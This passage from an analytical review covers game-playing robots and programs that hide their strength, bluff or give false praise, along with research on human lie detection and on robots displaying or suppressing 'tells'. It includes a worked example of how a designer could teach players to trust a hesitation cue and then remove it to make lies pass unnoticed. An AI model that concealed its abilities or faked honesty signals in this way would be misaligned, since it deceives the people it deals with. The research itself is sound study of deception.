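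Hsueh and Ikeda also point to a weakness in always choosing the move that keeps the odds closest to even. Such a program plays well when its opponent plays well and badly when she makes a mistake. A genuinely weak player has no reason to play this way, so an opponent could test for the pattern by blundering on purpose, though again she would have to be good enough to judge the reply.

Some people who played Nakamichi and Ito's program on a shogi website may have noticed that it adjusted its strength. Players won 47% of 6,447 games, and one of the few who thought the program too strong said it felt like being toyed with in the palm of its hand. But the researchers had told the website's players about the adjustment, so this player didn't have to discover it.

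A program can also hold back without deliberately losing. Cohen-Solal and Cazenave (2026), in *Minibal*, designed one that aims for the narrowest possible win, after an earlier version that aimed for an even result lost far too often. A player who keeps losing narrowly has no unearned win to be suspicious of, but the researchers have not yet tested the program on people.

People who know a robot can do better don't always think it is holding back. In *Monetary-Incentive Competition between Humans and Robots*, Kshirsagar, Dreyfuss and colleagues had 60 people race a robot arm at counting letters and moving blocks, with money at stake. In each of ten rounds, the program set the arm's speed at random so that it would score between 5 and 45 points. People averaged about 20, so most must have seen the arm work both much faster and much more slowly than they could.

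One participant wrote that "it was obvious when the robot was 'going easy' on me". The arm could have gone faster, but its speed was random and didn't depend on how the player was doing, so people had little reason to see consideration in it. The researchers found very few comments of this kind, and most people treated the arm as a machine or just a score to beat. Nobody asked participants whether the arm was holding back, so others may have thought so without writing it down.

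The same experiment suggests why a robot that loses on purpose may be popular even with people who don't notice. Participants liked the arm less the faster it went, rating it about 0.6 points lower on a five-point scale in its fastest rounds than in its slowest. In Sandoval and colleagues' study, players rated the robot that let them win 4.41 out of 5 for likeability and the normal one 4.21 (p = 0.044). Some may simply have liked an opponent they could beat.

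### An agent that shows its restraint

A robot can also hold back openly. In *Enryo as Considerate Action-Refraining*, Kawai, Fuse and colleagues (2026) studied whether people think a computer-controlled agent shows *enryo*, which is Japanese for holding back out of consideration for others. In their game, two people and the agent each steered a basket-shaped robot on a screen and tried to catch 15 falling apples as a team. The team gained 100 points for each apple caught and lost 100 for each apple dropped and each collision between baskets.

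One version of the agent always headed straight for the apple, even if it ran into a player who had got there first. The other headed for the apple only when it was the closest player. If someone else was closer, it stopped and moved back and forth in small steps. The researchers chose this movement because it resembles human hesitation and because people might have mistaken a plain stop for a fault.

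Twenty students played with both versions, in varying order. To hide the purpose of the study, the researchers also had them play an unrelated game and didn't mention enryo when introducing the experiment. *Impression of Robot that Flexibly Refrains from Actions in Human–Robot Cooperative Scenario* (Fuse, Nomoto and colleagues, 2022) had reported an earlier experiment suggesting that an agent's restraint makes people more active. But Kawai and colleagues thought its questionnaire might have led participants to see the restraint as considerate.

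Afterwards, the students watched a recording of their games and rated each agent. Their ratings for enryo, on a scale from 1 to 6, were significantly higher for the agent that held back, and they also found it more human-like and likeable. In the second experiment, 173 native Japanese speakers recruited online each watched a recording of one agent. The 93 who saw the agent that held back rated it higher for enryo and likeability than the 80 who saw the other one. They didn't find it significantly more human-like, although the researchers write in their discussion that they did.

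Kawai and colleagues compare ratings but don't report how many people took the restraint as intended. They also didn't ask people to explain the agent's behaviour in their own words, as Short and colleagues did with Nico's players. People who rated the agent's enryo were responding to an idea the questionnaire supplied, as they would be if asked whether a robot had outwitted them.

People may also have rated the agent higher because holding back saved the team points. If the agent goes for an apple that a player is about to catch and hits her basket, the team gains 100 points and loses 100. If it stays back, the team keeps the 100. The researchers argue that an agent that tries for every apple might be expected to seem more useful, but they don't account for the collisions. An agent that gave way even when it was closest to the apple, and doing so lowered the team's score, would be a better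 test of whether people see consideration.

Even so, these players had the evidence that the shogi beginners lacked. They saw the agent catch apples when it was closest, so they knew it could. They could also see that it stopped when one of them was closer, and its hesitation marked when it was holding back. None of this gave them a false belief about the agent's ability, so the agent didn't deceive them.

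Sandoval and colleagues' robot changed its hand almost as visibly, but it gave players few clues about why. The shogi program hid both the act and the reason.

Players can notice the restraint without thinking the agent is considerate. A player who has worked out the simple rule "it stops if someone else is closer" can predict the agent's behavior from the design stance. Kawai and colleagues also warn that people unfamiliar with enryo might see only hesitation or a lack of initiative. Their experiments had no version of the agent that stopped without moving back and forth, so it remains unclear how much the movement contributed.

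## Whether a robot's movements can give its bluff away

The designers of the agent in the apple game made it move back and forth while it held back so that players would notice. The designers of a deceptive robot don't want players to notice, so a player needs a sign they didn't intend to catch it bluffing. Card players look for such signs in each other and call them tells. Psychologists have tested for decades whether people can spot them, mostly by asking volunteers to judge which statements are lies.

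### How well people detect lies

Bond and DePaulo (2006), in *Accuracy of Deception Judgments*, combined 206 reports of experiments in which people judged whether others were lying. The 24,483 judges had no training or equipment. On average, they were right 54% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. They recognised 61% of the true statements and 47% of the lies.

People judged 47% of lies and 39% of truths to be lies. The average d′, a measure of how well people tell the two apart, was 0.24, so a randomly chosen lie would seem less honest than a randomly chosen truth only about 57% of the time. Police officers, judges and others whose work exposes them to lies did no better than other people when both groups judged the same statements.

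Judges who only heard the speaker were right 53% of the time, against 50.5% for those who watched silent video. Those who saw only the speaker's body did no better than chance. This isn't encouraging for people who play against robots, since many of the robots described so far deceived by moving rather than by talking.

In *I Told You So!* (Bogaard, Fieweger and Meijer, 2026), 246 people judged short accounts of bad experiences, half of them invented. They correctly identified 59% of the true accounts and 38% of the invented ones, about 49% overall. Whether they watched, heard or read the accounts made no significant difference.

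In *Truth Default Theory (TDT)*, the communication researcher Timothy Levine explains that people assume others are honest until something triggers suspicion, and that before then the possibility of a lie usually doesn't even occur to them. He thinks this is mostly good, because most people are honest most of the time and communication would hardly work without this trust. But a liar who triggers no suspicion gets away with it. Asking people to pick out lies in an experiment already makes them suspicious, so they may notice even fewer lies in everyday life.

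The theory is about communication between people, but it fits the card game, where nearly all the players trusted the Advisor until they lost and the robots celebrated. It fits a feinting opponent less well, because players of a competitive game expect tricks.

### Which signs give liars away

Levine (2018), in *Scientific Evidence and Cue Theories in Deception Research*, compared four meta-analyses of how liars behave. Only two signs distinguished lies from truths in every meta-analysis that measured them. Liars had wider pupils, by 0.39 standard deviations in the largest analysis, and higher voices, by 0.21. Someone who relied on pupil size alone, with the best possible cut-off, would be right about 58% of the time. Eye contact, smiling and shifts of posture were practically the same in lies and truths, although people around the world believe that liars avoid eye contact and act nervous.

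Even these small effects have shrunk as evidence has accumulated. In 1981, the figures were 1.49 for pupils and 2.26 for pitch. *Lessons From Pinocchio* uses simulations to show that small studies, and journals' tendency to publish positive results, may have greatly inflated many of the reported effects.

Individual experiments still tend to find at least one strong sign. By combining all the signs measured in one experiment, researchers can typically tell its lies from its truths about 68% of the time. But the useful sign changes between experiments, and a sign of lying in one is sometimes a sign of honesty in another. Levine thinks researchers have partly been fitting their formulas to the quirks of a few speakers. In one experiment he describes, two speakers differed by up to 2.72 standard deviations, while their lies differed from their truths by no more than 0.35.

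A particular person may well have a tell, but a stranger won't know what it is. Bond and DePaulo found that judges who had already seen a speaker could tell whether that person was lying 56% of the time, compared with 52% for judges who hadn't.

Levine recommends paying attention instead to what people say. He cites a trial at international airports in which some security agents learned to look for suspicious behaviour and others to question passengers about their stories. The first group caught 3% of the people posing as passengers, while the second caught two thirds.

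### Why a robot has no nerves to betray it

Most theories of tells assume that lying feels different from telling the truth. The liar may be afraid of getting caught, feel guilty, or have to think harder, and the strain shows in movements or a voice she can't fully control, which psychologists call leakage.

A robot gives no involuntary signs of lying unless someone builds them in, and nothing in the robots described here would produce them. The arm that feinted towards the wrong bottle followed a planned path, just as it did when it reached honestly, and Terada and Ito's slow robot needed no self-control to stay slow.

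A designer could build a tell into a robot by accident. For example, a program might need longer to plan a feint than a direct movement, and the delay would give the feint away. Such a tell would be much more useful to an opponent than a human one, because the robot would repeat it the same way every time and the opponent could learn it, at least until the designer noticed and removed it.

### A robot that leaks on purpose

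In *RoboLeaks*, the Naples group behind the systematic review (Esposito, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) proposes deliberately making a robot show signs of discomfort when it lies, partly for ethical reasons. They worry that people who repeatedly encounter deceptive robots will stop trusting them, and that children or people with cognitive impairments may become confused or distressed. But they also think some lies are kind, such as a therapy robot's white lie to encourage a patient. Signs of discomfort would let the robot tell the lie while warning the listener that it can deceive.

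They plan to test this with Mastermind, a game in which the player must work out a hidden row of four coloured pegs. After each guess, the robot places small pegs that accurately show how many colours and positions are right. Its only false feedback is its praise, which it gives however badly the student is doing.

The robot would be a Furhat, which has an animated face projected onto a mask-like head. One group of students would hear the false praise in a calm voice. Another would hear it from a robot that widens its eyes as if afraid and shows the signs in the table below. A control group would get accurate, neutral feedback. Everyone would first meet the robot in its neutral state to learn how it normally behaves.

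The middle column gives Levine's figures for how much each sign differs between people's lies and truths, in standard deviations. The last column shows how often someone using that sign alone would judge a person's statements correctly if half of them were lies.

| Sign planned for the robot | Difference in people | Correct judgements |
|---|---|---|
| Higher pitch on some words | 0.21 | 54% |
| Repeated words | 0.21 | 54% |
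| 50% more blinking | 0.07 | 51% |
| Pauses of 0.3 to 0.5 seconds | 0.01 | 50% |
| Fillers such as "uh" | 0.00 | 50% |

Most of these signs hardly help to tell when a person is lying, but a robot can be programmed to show them every time it lies and at no other time, which would make them perfectly reliable. They also match the popular image of a nervous liar, so students may understand them more easily than a real liar's behaviour.

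Students might also take a robot's pauses, repetitions and self-corrections for faults in its speech software. Nico's players often put its false announcements down to error. Esposito and colleagues, however, expect students to attribute more intention to the robot that leaks these cues. They cite earlier work in which people credited a robot with desires or plans because it glanced at an object, as if by accident.

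They also predict that the leaking robot will seem more human-like and more transparent than the others, or at least more transparent than the calm liar. They expect students to trust it more than the calm liar but less than the honest robot. The paper only proposes the experiment, and no results seem to have appeared by late 2026.

As planned, the experiment couldn't show whether the signs help people notice a lie. The researchers would measure human-likeness, perceived agency, transparency, engagement, performance and trust, but wouldn't ask students whether they believed the praise. No group would meet a robot that looks nervous while telling the truth, so the experiment couldn't measure how often the signs make people doubt a truthful robot. A student who reads the pegs can also tell without the signs that she doesn't deserve the praise.

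The ethical argument also has a problem. If the student recognises the signs, the praise probably won't encourage her, and if she doesn't, the signs haven't warned her. Esposito and colleagues describe the signs as subtle and even subconscious, but it's hard to see how a warning she doesn't consciously register could protect her.

### What players' hands reveal about their pieces

Designers could copy the signs people show when they bluff instead of inventing new ones. Tashiro, Yonezawa and Yamazoe (2025), in *Unconscious and Intentional Human Motion Cues for Expressive Robot-Arm Motion Design*, looked for these signs in Geister, a board game whose pieces are good and evil ghosts. Players can't see which of their opponent's ghosts are good. A player wins by capturing all of the opponent's good ghosts and, in the researchers' small version, loses by capturing the single evil one. Each player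 therefore wants to protect the good ghosts and tempt the opponent into taking the evil one.

The researchers tracked the wrists of four experienced players over ten games and analysed 29 forward moves. They divided each move into six phases, from reaching for the piece to withdrawing the hand. When players moved a good ghost, they tended to put it down more slowly, pause for less time before letting go and pull their hand back faster.

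Only the shorter pause was significant at the 5% level. With four players, one person's habits could account for much of the pattern. The researchers didn't test whether opponents could use these differences to tell the ghosts apart.

They then asked eight other people to move a piece in a way that showed whether they wanted the opponent to take it. Most pulled their hand back faster from the piece they were offering, but in the games, players had pulled back faster from the pieces they wanted to keep.

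A small robot arm then moved a piece along the same path at different speeds and with different pauses. Ten people rated the movements, both in person and on video. On video, they thought a fast withdrawal showed more desire for the opponent to capture the piece. This matched how people had used the movement when signalling deliberately, but it was the opposite of what it meant in real play.

An opponent who read a fast withdrawal this way would leave the piece alone. But if the robot had copied the timing of people in real games, the piece would more often be a good ghost, which she needs to capture. Copying a human tell could therefore mislead people even if no one intended it to.

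However, the ratings only weakly support this. People rated seven qualities for six changes of timing in two settings, which makes 84 comparisons if the researchers tested them all. By chance alone, about four would reach the 5% level and eight the 10% level, and Tashiro and colleagues report three and eight. The one result about wanting the piece captured also did not appear when the same people watched the actual robot.

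### When a robot hesitates before giving advice

People do seem to respond strongly to a simpler sign, slowness. *Emergence of communication through mind-reading* (Ito, 2015), a report on Ito's research with Terada, describes people who had to ask a robot for advice on something they knew nothing about. They were much less likely to take the advice when the robot reacted a little slowly and moved less briskly. The report gives no figures.

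Terada, Yamada and colleagues (2013) describe what is probably the same research in *Expressing Certainty of a Mobile Robot with Artificial Subtle Expressions*. They made a mobile robot hesitate as it turned to the person, to show that it had little confidence in the advice it was about to give. Delaying the turn had more effect than slowing it.

The robot's hesitation was meant to express doubt, not dishonesty, and people may well have understood it that way, so it is an ambiguous sign of lying. If the Advisor had hesitated before pointing to the wrong card, some players might have ignored its tip and kept their coins, but perhaps because they thought it was unsure. In that case, they would have escaped the deception without noticing it, as a few viewers of the robot arm's feint did. In the apple game, people took a similar hesitation as a sign of consideration.

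Hesitation is also a weak clue to whether a person is lying. In the largest meta-analysis, which drew on 32 studies of response time, liars and truth-tellers differed by just 0.02 standard deviations.

### Signs that a designer can fake

A robot's hesitation helps players detect its lies only if it hesitates more often when it lies than when it tells the truth. A designer who can program this difference can also remove it whenever that is advantageous.

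Suppose a robot makes 100 statements, of which 20 are false, and hesitates before 16 of the false ones and 8 of the true ones. A player who has learned this pattern should put the chance of a lie at 67% when the robot hesitates and about 5% when it doesn't. If the designer then removes the hesitation from the false statements, about 22% of the statements made without hesitation will be false. The player will still trust them as if the figure were 5%, so she will be less careful than if the robot had never hesitated.

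The trick resembles the Advisor's nine honest rounds, except that the player learns to trust a sign of honesty rather than the advice itself. The designer could also make the robot hesitate before giving good advice so that the player rejects it.

People may judge a machine more harshly for a misleading signal if the signal is human-like. Komatsu, Kobayashi and colleagues studied systems that used speech sounds to show how sure they were of a suggestion (*確信度表出における人間らしい表現とArtificial Subtle Expressionsとの比較*, roughly "A comparison of human-like expressions and artificial subtle expressions in conveying confidence", 2012). When the confidence didn't match the quality of the suggestion, people thought worse of a system that had expressed it in a human-like way than of one that had used simple artificial sounds.

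Even the honest use of leakage involves some pretence, because a robot that looks nervous shows a feeling it doesn't have. This is superficial state deception, the kind that harmed trust most in the Naples group's own assistive game. That is a reason to doubt the group's prediction that a lie will do less damage if the robot shows signs of discomfort.

Players can check whether a sign of deception is reliable only if they find out afterwards which statements or movements were deceptive. In the bottle game, they found out after every feint, so they could have learned to recognize such a sign. In ShakeTime!, players never found out during the game which declared winners were false, so they would have learned very little even if the referee had hesitated before every wrong call.
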